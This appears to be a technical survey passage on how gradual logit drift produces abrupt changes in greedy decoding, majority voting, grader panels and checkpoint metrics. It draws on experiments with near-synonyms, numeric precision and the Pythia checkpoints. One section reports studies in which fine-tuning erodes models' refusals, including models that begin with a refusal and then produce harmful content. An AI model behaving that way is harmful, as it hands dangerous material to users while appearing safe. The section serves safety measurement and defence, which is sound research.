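If a single token determines the answer and each candidate token means something different, a majority vote over many samples agrees with greedy decoding at any temperature, because both return the most likely token. An image classifier also makes a single decision, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its ordinary accuracy, which scores the top-ranked label, therefore equals its majority-vote accuracy. When a model chooses between P for positive and N for negative, its majority vote and greedy output both change where the logit margin between the two tokens crosses zero.

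The greedy and majority-vote thresholds can differ when several tokens share a meaning. In the earlier example, "Sure" was the most likely opening token, but "I" and "Sorry" together were more likely than "Sure". Greedy decoding therefore produces compliance, while a majority vote over many samples produces a refusal if it counts all refusals together. At a temperature of 0.2, refusals are no longer more likely in total, so the vote also produces compliance. The point at which a vote changes can therefore depend on the sampling temperature, unlike the point at which two single tokens are equally likely.

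Models that reason before answering can reach the same answer by many routes. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the answer with the highest total probability over all reasoning paths:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_r \pi(r, y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(r, y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model responds to prompt $x$ with the reasoning $r$ and the answer $y$. Greedy decoding follows only one path. Suppose a model has three lines of reasoning and its choice between them rests on one early token. The first leads to "12" and has a probability of 0.40, while the second and third lead to "15" and have 0.30 each. Greedy decoding gives 12, and a large vote gives 15 because 60% of samples end there.

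In such a model, the two readouts would change at different checkpoints. If training gradually raises the first path's probability and lowers the others equally, the greedy output changes to 12 when the first path's probability passes one third. The vote changes when that probability passes one half, by which time the margin at the early token has grown by 0.69 nats. A researcher using both readouts would see two sudden changes even though the probabilities shifted gradually.

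Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that greedy decoding and majority voting often disagree on mathematics problems. They compared greedy decoding with votes of 8 or 32 samples at temperature 1, using four models on GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic word problems) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). Voting was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 5.6 to 11.5 percentage points. The difference was largest for Llemma-7B on GSM8K, where greedy decoding scored 68.5% and voting scored 80.0%. For each point of difference, the two methods must give different answers on at least 1% of the problems. Disagreements that cancel out, or in which both answers are wrong, would raise that percentage.

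### From juries to language models

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury deciding between two outcomes, in which each juror is right with the same probability and independently of the others. Adding jurors brings the majority's chance of being right towards 1 if that probability is above one half, and towards 0 if it is below. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) treats this jury theorem as a phase transition at one half and derives an exponential error bound on each side of it.

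A voting system can jump in this way even when the typical voter is better than chance throughout. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, analysed classifiers that vote on whether an item belongs to a class. As the number of classifiers grows, the vote accepts every member if the average classifier accepts members more than half the time, and accepts none if the rate is below half. The same rule applies to non-members. Suppose half the items are members, the average classifier wrongly accepts 30% of non-members, and its acceptance rate for members rises from 45% to 55%. The average classifier's accuracy rises from 57.5% to 62.5%, while the accuracy of a majority vote among a very large number of classifiers rises from 50% to 100%.

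Voting can also hide change. The machine-learning algorithm AdaBoost trains classifiers one after another and combines them by a weighted vote. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) describes a 1998 observation by Schapire and colleagues that adding classifiers often improved accuracy on new data even after the vote classified all the training data correctly. Schapire's group explained this by the margin of the vote, which is the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong ones, divided by the total weight. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at an even split. The margins could still grow after training error reached zero.

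Wang and colleagues later applied voting to language models with a method called "self-consistency", which samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most frequent answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote of 40 samples raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Experiments contradict the guide's suggestion that more samples always improve accuracy, and Condorcet's result also gives a reason to doubt it.

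### What voting does to accuracy

Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that taking a majority vote over more samples can make a model less accurate. They sampled GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000. More samples helped on easy questions, where the correct answer was the model's most likely one, and hurt on hard questions, where it was not. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples was always wrong.

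An example with two possible answers per question reproduces the rise and fall. If the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, its accuracy is 62.5% with one sample, 64.6% with a vote of three, 62.2% with eleven and 51% with 101. Accuracy on the easy questions soon gets close to 100%, after which the continuing decline on the hard ones lowers the average.

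With enough samples, majority-vote accuracy settles at the share of questions whose most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*, where they measure it on published samples. One set contained 256 replies to each MATH500 problem from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at temperature 0.8. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Vote accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, although at least one of the 256 replies was correct on 88% of problems. The correct answer had more than half the votes on only 20% of problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority.

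Because of the modal ceiling, the accuracy of a large majority vote at each training checkpoint is close to the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common one. It therefore changes only when the most common answer changes on some problem. As with the greedy rate over a set of prompts, accuracy can jump if many problems have similar vote margins, but changes more gradually if the margins vary.

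Voting can change accuracy on individual questions much more than it changes average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples at temperature 0.7 for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. A majority vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Before analysing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna registered a prediction that voting would hurt on at least a third of questions. On those 151, it hurt on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The Llama result is the weaker of the two because the model's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

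Both findings follow from the threshold. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time on each of two questions and 45% of the time on a third, and the correct answer is the most common one only on the third. A large vote lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points on each of the first two questions and raises it by 55 on the third. Average accuracy rises from 31.7% to 33.3%, even though accuracy falls on two of the three questions.

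Bahuguna also tested two rules for deciding when to trust the vote, one based on agreement between samples and the other on the average uncertainty of their tokens. Both gave almost the same accuracy as always voting with 64 samples. Even when at least three-quarters of Llama's samples agreed, the leading answer was right on only 28.6% of questions. For a Qwen3-4B model trained on mathematics, however, *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the leading answer's accuracy fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell.

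The third signal was the margin at the answer itself, calculated as the log-probability of the option letter the model gave minus that of the most probable other letter. Bahuguna measured it only for Qwen. On 69 held-out test questions, samples that disagreed with the leading answer still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. Over the whole benchmark, correct samples exceeded 10 nats somewhat more often than incorrect ones (82.0% against 76.2%), but Bahuguna found no detectable difference when comparing samples of the same question. The margin therefore did not help identify which answer to a given question to trust, although Bahuguna did not test a voting rule based on it.

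Qwen's reasoning had apparently settled the choice before it wrote the option letter, whichever letter that was. The majority vote can change because more samples follow one line of reasoning, while the margin at the final letter stays above 20 nats in samples ending in either answer. Anyone tracking that margin during training on a single reply would miss the drift that changes the vote, but could see it in the share of samples ending in each answer.

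### Correlated votes

All the formulas so far assume independent votes. If votes share a source of error, adding more of them doesn't cancel it, and the threshold stays soft. When every pair of votes has correlation $\rho$, Bay and Yearick show that the share of votes for an answer varies as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. This effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. For two answers and a very large vote, they approximate the chance that an answer with average rate $s$ wins as

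$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-1/2}{\sqrt{\rho\,s(1-s)}}\right)$$

With an unlimited number of votes and a correlation of 0.01 between them, raising an answer's rate from 0.45 to 0.55 increases its chance of winning the majority from 16% to 84%. A majority of 101 independent votes gives the same result. If the correlation is 0.1, the chance rises only from 38% to 62%.

The pattern of correlation matters as well as its size. Zhu considers voters in a sequence whose correlation fades with distance, from $\gamma$ between neighbours to $\gamma^2$ between voters two places apart, and so on. The variance of a large vote is then larger than with independent voters by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.8. Making the threshold equally steep therefore takes about nine times as many votes, but it is still possible.

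Repeated samples from one model on one prompt are close to independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions on MATH500 and estimated a correlation of about 0.0007 within a problem, which would allow roughly 1,400 effective votes. Shared errors are more plausible when a group of samples shares a randomly chosen prompt wording or the same opening text.

Pooling different problems softens the threshold in a similar way, because some are much easier than others. Bay and Yearick found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 between samples of the same problem when they pooled whole benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.4 and two possible answers per problem, the approximation has vote accuracy rising from 44% to 56% as average accuracy per sample rises from 45% to 55%. On such a varied benchmark, voting makes the curve only slightly steeper, even though it makes each problem's result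 nearly all-or-nothing.

### Votes by graders

Evaluators may also classify a reply by majority vote, with several graders, often language models, each deciding whether it is a refusal. This adds a threshold after the ones that produced the reply. Suppose three graders judge how evasive a reply is on a scale from 0 to 100, and count it as a refusal above 40, 50 and 60 respectively. As training moves a typical reply from 45 to 55, the number of graders calling it a refusal rises from one to two, and the recorded verdict changes from "answered" to "refused".

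If the graders' verdicts vary at random, a panel sharpens the result much less than its size suggests, because graders tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language models acting as judges on about 1,000 items with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, making the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong, and a shared grading mistake can change the recorded behaviour rate at the same checkpoint for every grader.

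### Votes during training

Most of these experiments sampled finished models, so they don't show how vote accuracy develops during training. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots the average accuracy of single samples beside the accuracy of a four-sample vote during training on mathematics problems. The plots were meant to compare training algorithms, and the algorithm that optimised the vote seemed to do better on both measures. Four votes are too few to test for a sharp threshold. With two possible answers and ties broken at random, the slope of vote accuracy against single-sample accuracy is only 1.5 at one half, the same as with three votes.

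Training can also use the vote as its objective, and the threshold then affects the scores themselves. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) finds that when reinforcement learning rewards the success of a majority vote, the training signal concentrates around the tipping point. For a vote of 101, the slope formula gives about 8 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.001 when it has a probability of 0.3. A model trained this way could learn slowly for a long time and then quickly near the threshold, where its sampled probabilities and the vote's success rate would both rise faster.

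Some methods have no answer key, so they treat the majority answer as correct. For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that more samples make this label more stable but cannot correct it when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Training then rewards the wrong answer until the correct one's probability passes one half. A sudden change in the vote during such training may therefore accompany a real reversal in the direction the scores are moving.

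## Fine-tuning experiments that measured scores and output together

Showing that a smooth drift in scores caused a sudden change in output requires recording both during the same training run, which few fine-tuning experiments have done. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni measured most often, after every training step. They concluded that the scores moved smoothly and that the softmax alone caused the jumps they saw. Their results rule out one rival explanation, but some of their figures imply that the scores jumped too.

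### Ten near-synonyms

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni chose ten unfinished sentences, each with a correct next word and a near-synonym that competes with it. For example, the correct word after "She watched thirty years of hard work reduced to" is "ashes", and the competitor is "rubble". They fine-tuned five main models on these sentences, the largest with about 410 million parameters. They trained on one sentence per step, cycling through the ten in a fixed order.

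To measure which word was ahead, they built an "order parameter", a term from physics for a quantity that shows which state a system is in:

$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\,(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, while $G_{ig}$ and $G_{ic}$ measure how nearly parallel its stored vector is to those of the correct word $g$ and the competitor $c$. The sum covers the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to reach 95% of the probability. A token raises $\Phi$ if its vector is closer in direction to the correct word's than to the competitor's, and otherwise lowers it. Separating out the two words themselves gives

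$$\Phi = (p_g - p_c)(1-G^2) + \sum_{i \neq g,c} p_i\,(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2)$$

where $G$ is the similarity between the two words. For "longing" and "yearning" it is 0.85, so the first term is only 28% of the difference between their probabilities. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni treat a positive $\Phi$ as success for the correct word. But $\Phi$ does not depend on which token has the highest logit, so a change in its sign is not necessarily a change in greedy output.

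The sharpest jump came in SmolLM-360M under full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Little changed for "longing" for several steps. At step 9, its probability rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95 and $\Phi$ jumped by 0.69. This jump in $\Phi$ was 33.7 times the average change per step and made up about two-thirds of all the movement in the 50-step run. Yet the reported gap between "longing" and "yearning" grew by only 0.009 nats, about as much as in earlier steps. "Purpose", whose competitor "meaning" is much less similar to it ($G$ = 0.30), improved gradually, and its largest change in one step was only 4.3 times the average.

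Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the difference to the shape of the softmax curve. They say the gap between two close synonyms grows slowly along the flat part of the curve for many steps, then reaches the steep part, where the next small increase changes the probabilities greatly. They call the resulting jumps "phantom transitions" because nothing in the network changes abruptly. The training loss also fell smoothly throughout.

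### What the frozen vectors rule out

The rival explanation was a phase transition, an abrupt reorganisation of the geometry of the word vectors. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni tested it by repeating the experiment with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to some of its layers. The word vectors therefore stay fixed. The table shows how many sentences had a sharp jump, meaning that the largest change in $\Phi$ was more than five times the average.

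| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, word vectors frozen |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-2-medium | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

LLaMA-3.2-1B, added for this test, kept all ten jumps. In a separate LoRA run on Pythia-70M, four of the eight sentences in the results also had sharp jumps. Movement of the word vectors can't have caused these or any of the other jumps that survived. It is also an unlikely cause under full fine-tuning, where the vectors turned by only about a thousandth of a radian.

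The jumps that vanished are harder to interpret, because LoRA both freezes the word vectors and slows training. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni estimate that full fine-tuning changes SmolLM-360M's scores about 35 times as fast as LoRA at the same learning rate, and the comparison used the same learning rate for both. Under LoRA, two of the nine words they analysed had not overtaken their competitors after 50 steps, and five more overtook theirs only at step 41 or later. Training every weight except the word vectors would have separated the effect of freezing them from that of slower training.

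The counts also depend on the cut-off ratio of five. The ratio for "relief" fell from 5.5 under full fine-tuning to 4.8 under LoRA, so it counts as a lost jump, although the shape of its path barely changed. The ratio for "longing" fell from 33.7 to 4.2, which is much more convincing evidence of a lost jump.

Nobody has explained the LLaMA result. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni ruled out their first suspicion, that the model had a separate, unfrozen set of output vectors, when they found that it uses the same frozen vectors for input and output. They suggested other architectural differences as possible causes but tested none of them.

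### The missing 2.9 nats

LoRA leaves the words' stored vectors unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that the scores change smoothly, because logits also depend on the vector that the network computes from the text, which LoRA can change. We have to examine the scores directly to know whether they moved smoothly, and the "longing" case is inconsistent.

Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.95 takes a gain of 2.94 nats in log-odds. A word's log-odds against all other tokens can't rise by more than its largest gain on any single one of them. If the reported probabilities are right, "longing" therefore gained at least 2.9 nats on some token in one step. Because the slope of the softmax is limited, a gain of 0.009 nats on every competitor would have raised its probability only from 0.500 to about 0.502.

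The scores themselves jumped under either of two possible explanations. The true gap between "longing" and "yearning" may have changed much more than the reported gap. Or the gap may have grown by only 0.009 nats, as reported, while the score of "longing" rose relative to other words. In that case, "yearning" must have had less than 3% of the probability before the jump, and competition between the near-synonyms contributed little to it.

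The gap that Prakash and Dontabhaktuni plotted is not the one the decoder uses because, as the caption to their plot acknowledges, it leaves out the lengths of the word vectors. If $a_g$ and $a_c$ are the values they plotted for the two words, and $\ell_g$ and $\ell_c$ are the lengths of the words' vectors, the true gap is

$$z_g - z_c = \ell_g a_g - \ell_c a_c$$

If the lengths are 1.0 and 0.9 and both plotted values rise together from 20 to 50, the plotted gap stays at zero while the true gap grows from 2 to 5 nats. Something similar seems to have happened with "ashes", whose plotted gap stayed negative for the whole run even though $\Phi$ turned positive at step 4. The mismatch is even larger in the two Pythia models because they compute logits from a separate set of output vectors, whereas the formulas use the input vectors.

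The reported values of $\Phi$ are also inconsistent. No token can contribute more than $\sqrt{1-G^2}$ times its probability, so $\Phi$ for "longing" cannot exceed 0.53, and when the word's probability is 0.95 it cannot exceed 0.30. In the text, $\Phi$ jumps from −0.1 to +0.95, which would also be a jump of 1.05 rather than 0.69. This may be only an error in the write-up, but it leaves some doubt about what happened at step 9.

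Even without these discrepancies, a steady drift in the logits would not produce so sharp a jump after the softmax. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni illustrate their mechanism with a calculated example in which the gap between two words as similar as "longing" and "yearning" changes at a constant rate. The largest step in that example is 2.3 times the average step, compared with 33.7 times in the experiment. They place the steep part of the curve at a gap of 1.5 to 2 nats, but a gap that starts near zero and grows by 0.01 nats per step would reach only 0.5 nats by the end of the run.

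Their equation for the drift also greatly underestimates the speed of training. It predicts that the gap needs about $1/(\eta(1-G))$ steps to grow by one nat, or more than 300,000 steps at the learning rate they used, but "longing" pulled ahead in nine steps. The equation treats the network's final vector as if gradient descent adjusted it directly, but each step adjusts weights in every layer, and their effects on that vector can add up. It also assumes training on the same sentence at every step, whereas the schedule returned to each sentence only once every ten steps. If the steps count from one, step 9 trained the model on the sentence for "terror", and "longing" jumped as a side effect.

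Prakash and Dontabhaktuni tested the framework on a new model, gpt-neo-125m, by predicting how high a learning rate it would need under LoRA for the correct words to overtake their competitors. Their prediction was within 2.1% of the measured value. It relied on a constant averaged over three other models, whose individual values ranged from 0.90 to 2.83. Using any one model's value would have given an error of between 22% and 85%, so some of the accuracy was probably luck. The test also measured only whether a word overtakes its competitor within a given amount of training, not how evenly the gap between them changes during that training.

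The experiment is good evidence that changes in the word vectors did not cause the jumps, but weak evidence that the true margin changed smoothly. No one has yet plotted the unscaled logits at every step, which would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### Gaps with the wrong competitor

The Pythia-70M run shows another problem with tracking two named words. The gap between "terror" and its competitor "fear" grew by 5.99 nats in 50 steps, the largest gain of any sentence in the run. But the probability of "terror" rose only from 0.0002 to 0.078, and $\Phi$ became more negative. When Prakash and Dontabhaktuni removed each near-synonym from the fine-tuned model's choices, the probability of the correct word rose by at most 5% of its value. By then, nearly all the competition came from other tokens, so the tracked gap was no longer close to the logit margin.

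Preference training can produce the same problem on a larger scale. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies and rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a DPO run on Pythia-410M, the log-probability of preferred replies fell by 11.90 and that of rejected replies by 26.35, while that of the model's own top-scoring output rose by 5.85. The preferred replies therefore gained 14.45 on the rejected ones, which would look like improvement if plotted alone, but they lost 17.75 to the output the model already favoured.

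These figures cover whole sequences, and the top-scoring output is not necessarily what a user would see. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tracks a similar sequence during DPO, built by feeding the model a fixed text and taking the top token at each position. Greedy decoding instead feeds each chosen token back into the model, so it could produce quite different text.

### From "I" to "Sure"

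*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals, gives a more direct record of greedy output. It proposes a way to filter out fine-tuning data that would damage a model's safety training. The filter needs a score that changes smoothly as a model becomes less likely to refuse, so it uses the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the first position of the reply to a harmful request. As in the earlier examples, "I" typically begins a refusal and "Sure" a compliant reply.

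To justify the choice, they recorded the top-scoring first token, which is the one greedy decoding outputs, at successive fine-tuning steps while three models lost their tendency to refuse. At the start, "I" scored highest for every harmful prompt in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. By the end, "Sure" scored highest for all or nearly all prompts in each model, and "I" for none. The change took 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 20 to 25 in Llama-2-7B.

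The change was spread over 10 or more steps. The margins for different prompts evidently crossed zero at different steps, as they would if they differed at the start. With checkpoints 50 steps apart, the same run could look like a complete reversal between one checkpoint and the next.

Hu and colleagues also plotted the logit difference during training alongside a failure rate, the share of replies to 100 harmful questions that contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. In all three models, the logit difference began to fall when the failure rate began to rise, so it gave no early warning. It is still a reasonable stand-in for the failure rate, which is all the filter requires.

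If every prompt had started with a wide margin that shrank slowly, the logit difference would have fallen for some time before any reply changed. The plots show no such early warning, which has at least two possible explanations. The margins may have fallen so fast that the delay was too short to see, or a few prompts may have started close to the threshold and crossed it almost as soon as the average moved. The second seems likely for Qwen2.5-7B, where some other token scored highest on about 15% of prompts from the beginning. Separate curves for each prompt would distinguish the two explanations, but the plots show only the aggregate.

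The two curves also measure slightly different things, since the logit difference covers only two tokens and the failure rate depends on the wording of whole replies. Because the list of refusal phrases includes "do not", a compliant reply containing those words would count as a refusal. However, the logit of "Sure" still rose in a run where the compliant replies in the training data began with other words, so the score seems to reflect a broader shift towards compliance, not just a memorised first word.

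### Refusal openings before and after training

Phrases capture more of a refusal than single tokens do. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 48 harmful requests to five models that can write code and calculated the total probability that a reply would open with any of 22 refusal phrases. They compared each original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained without protection and one with SafeHold, a defence that also trains the model on complete refusals.

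| State of the model | Refusal-opening probability, range over five models | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.52–0.92 | 0.86 |
| After fine-tuning without the defence | 0.03–0.07 | 0.05 |
| After fine-tuning with the defence | 0.34–0.77 | 0.59 |

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the fall from 0.86 to 0.05 is a change of about 4.8 nats in the log-odds of the average probability. Spread evenly over the 600 training steps, it would be only 0.008 nats per step. But comparing finished models shows only the size of the shift in the scores, not when or how quickly it happened, so the whole change could have happened in 20 steps. The speed of the change in GradShield's models makes an early, rapid fall plausible.

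The opening of a reply was also a poor guide to the rest of it. After another fine-tuning run, Tian and colleagues grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would begin by refusing. On 22 of the 32 requests with a probability above 0.9, the model began with a refusal and then produced harmful content. It did the same on 52 of the 68 requests with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. For this model, a plot of the first-token margin would have shown refusal still well ahead after most of the replies had stopped being refusals, because the deciding margins came later in the reply.

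The results with the defence support the same conclusion. With the defence, the models were less likely to open with a refusal than they were before fine-tuning, yet their average failure rate on three sets of harmful coding requests was 23%, compared with 52% for the original models. The opening probabilities were measured on a different set of requests, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Still, ranking these models by their opening probabilities alone would be unreliable.

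### Public checkpoint series

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, plot score differences during training much more often. Most of them work on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, because several developers have released checkpoints from it, including 154 for each Pythia model. In 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked four tasks through the Pythia checkpoints, using logit differences for two and probability differences for the other two.

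These studies usually report forced-choice accuracy, which measures how often one specified token scores higher than another. Like greedy decoding, this metric applies a threshold to a score difference, but neither token has to be the model's highest-scoring token. The results therefore show how a threshold behaves in real training runs, but they don't necessarily describe the text a model would write.

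Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, plotted logit difference and accuracy for unfinished sentences in which two people go to a shop and one of them, named again, gives a drink to the other. If Mary and John go and John gives the drink, the correct continuation is "Mary". Early in pretraining, the Pythia models favoured the repeated name for a time. At the low point, around step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, and the average logit difference was −0.75 nats. By the end of training, the average was +3.79 and accuracy was close to 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so the reversal was not visible in the loss.

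At the low point, the average logit difference was −0.75 and accuracy was 31.7%. If the differences follow a normal distribution, these figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 nats across prompts. The average would then have to move by about 4 nats to take accuracy from 10% to 90%. That would make the threshold nearly as gradual as the sampled curve for a single prompt, even though Dahiya and Blondin built their prompts from templates, which might have been expected to give similar margins.

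At the low point, the repeated name ranked about 15th in the vocabulary on average, with a probability of 0.024, and the correct name about 29th, with a probability of 0.012. The difference between their scores crossed zero while both names were far below the top-ranked token, so a user decoding greedily would not have seen the change.

The low point came within the first 3,000 steps, but Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, which limits how precisely these series can locate it. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also used a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 50 steps around this period, and placed its low point at step 2,850.

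Scoring rules can add a threshold. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A model scored a point only if it got both sentences right. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, so they were right on half the sentences but scored under 2%. By step 2,000, ten versions of the 410-million-parameter model had a median score of 96.9%. If a model steadily learned to favour "are" after plural subjects, its score would not rise until "are" overtook "is", and it could then gain points on many pairs at once.

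From that point to the end of training, the median score fell to 91.7%, although the typical gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong verbs rose slightly, from 3.35 to 3.39 nats. A few sentences can cross the threshold while the average gap holds steady. The one-billion-parameter model showed the same decline, and its errors at the end of training came from sentences where a nearby noun differed in number from the subject.

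*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied a case in which the output depends on more than two tokens. It tested whether OLMo-2 models could use labelled examples in a prompt to label a new item correctly. When each label appeared only once in the prompt, the smaller model never managed the task, although its average margin varied between −3.5 and −0.5 nats over six checkpoints. The larger model's average margin had turned positive by 630 billion training tokens, when it was +0.86 nats, but accuracy was still only 0.67. Each test used only thirty prompts, so these rates are approximate.

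The same experiment shows how sparse checkpoints can make a change look sudden. On these prompts, the smaller model gave a label, right or wrong, 60% of the time at its third checkpoint and 13% of the time at its fourth, 250,000 training steps later.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) searches for abrupt changes in the continuous measure itself. It compares how well OPT, another language model, predicts the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 1,000 pairs per category, then applies statistical tests for change points to the gap between the two, alongside ordinary accuracy. This avoids treating a jump in accuracy as evidence of a jump in the scores, but the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the tests can locate a change.

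Sometimes the continuous measure also changes suddenly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) followed the training of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, as some of its components learned to direct attention to grammatically related words. The standard accuracy measure counts how often the correct word receives the most attention. The amount of attention the correct word receives, which involves no such threshold, rose about as abruptly. Attention weights pass through a softmax, which can steepen a curve somewhat, but the abrupt rise did not depend on counting only the top-ranked word.

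## Experiments that disturb the scores without further training

Every training step changes all of a model's logits at once, so a cleaner way to test the threshold is to shift a trained model's logits slightly, without further training, and see which greedy tokens change. Rounding can produce these shifts, because the same weights give slightly different logits when the number format, server software or batch size changes. If two runs with different settings process the same text, researchers can measure the shift at every token and compare it with the gap between the top two logits.

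### The flip condition

Suppose token $a$ has the highest logit and a disturbance adds $\delta_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. A competitor $v$ then overtakes $a$ if $z_v + \delta_v > z_a + \delta_a$, which rearranges to

$$\delta_v - \delta_a > z_a - z_v$$

The left side is the competitor's gain on the leader, and the right side is the original gap. This is the exact flip condition stated earlier. Any competitor can meet it, so the new leader doesn't have to be the old runner-up. If B trails A by 0.1 nats and C trails A by 0.3, a disturbance that raises B by 0.05 and C by 0.4 makes C the greedy token.

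A simpler bound shows when no flip is possible. No token can gain more on another than the span of the disturbance, which is its largest value minus its smallest:

$$\delta_v - \delta_a \le \max_u \delta_u - \min_u \delta_u \le 2\max_u |\delta_u|$$

The greedy token therefore stays the same if the span is smaller than the top token's margin over the runner-up. This is always the case when every logit changes by less than half that margin. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove this bound and a matching one for sampling. At temperature $T$, a disturbance with span $s$ can move at most $\tanh(s/4T)$ of the total probability from some tokens to others. At temperature 1, a span of 0.1 nats moves at most 2.5% of the probability, but it can change the greedy token wherever the margin is below 0.1 nats.

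Exceeding the no-flip bound does not guarantee a flip, because in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the largest score change usually falls on a token whose score is far too low for it to be chosen.

Neither result depends on what disturbs the scores, so both also apply to a training step. However, both take the size of the disturbance as given. Experiments with rounding or batching can confirm the threshold rule, but they can't show how far or how evenly training moves a margin.

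### Two ways of rounding the same model

Many models run in one of two 16-bit number formats, FP16 or BF16. FP16 stores ten binary digits of each number's fraction and BF16 stores seven, so BF16 rounds eight times as coarsely. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compared the formats on 100 arithmetic problems, and 59 of TinyLlama's replies diverged, as described earlier. The table compares the first changed token in those replies with matched positions in the 41 replies that agreed.

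| Quantity | Replies that diverged | Replies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between formats in the last layer's internal vector | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Difference between formats in the logits | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Gap between the top two logits (nats) | 0.04 | 5.73 |

The first two rows give the length of the whole error vector. Both errors were slightly larger where the replies agreed than where they diverged. Rounding changed a typical logit by about 0.026 nats, so whether the replies diverged depended mainly on how close the second-highest logit was to the highest. In 30 of the 59 diverging replies, the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16.

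The size of the error did not distinguish the two groups. This result is more informative than the small margins, which the flip condition guarantees whenever the disturbance is small.

Wherever the top two logits were less than 0.001 nats apart, the researchers then used 32-bit numbers to repeat the final multiplication, which turns the internal vector into logits. Only about 1% of steps met this condition, but the number of identical replies rose from 41 to 63. Recalculating just the top two tokens worked as well as recalculating the whole vocabulary. In another 29 diverging replies, the gap was above 0.001 at the first changed token, so the repair did not apply. The researchers attribute these divergences to rounding errors from earlier layers, which the final multiplication cannot undo.

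Wu and Xu tested stronger disturbances. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions and compared the logits for the first token of each reply with those from a 32-bit reference.

| Setup | Largest change in any logit, average (nats) | Probability moved at temperature 1, average | Prompts whose greedy token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 3 of 500 |
| BF16 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 9 of 500 |
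| BF16, weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.97 | 3.6% | 22 of 500 |
| BF16, extra rounding inside the attention layers | 2.07 | 7.1% | 37 of 500 |

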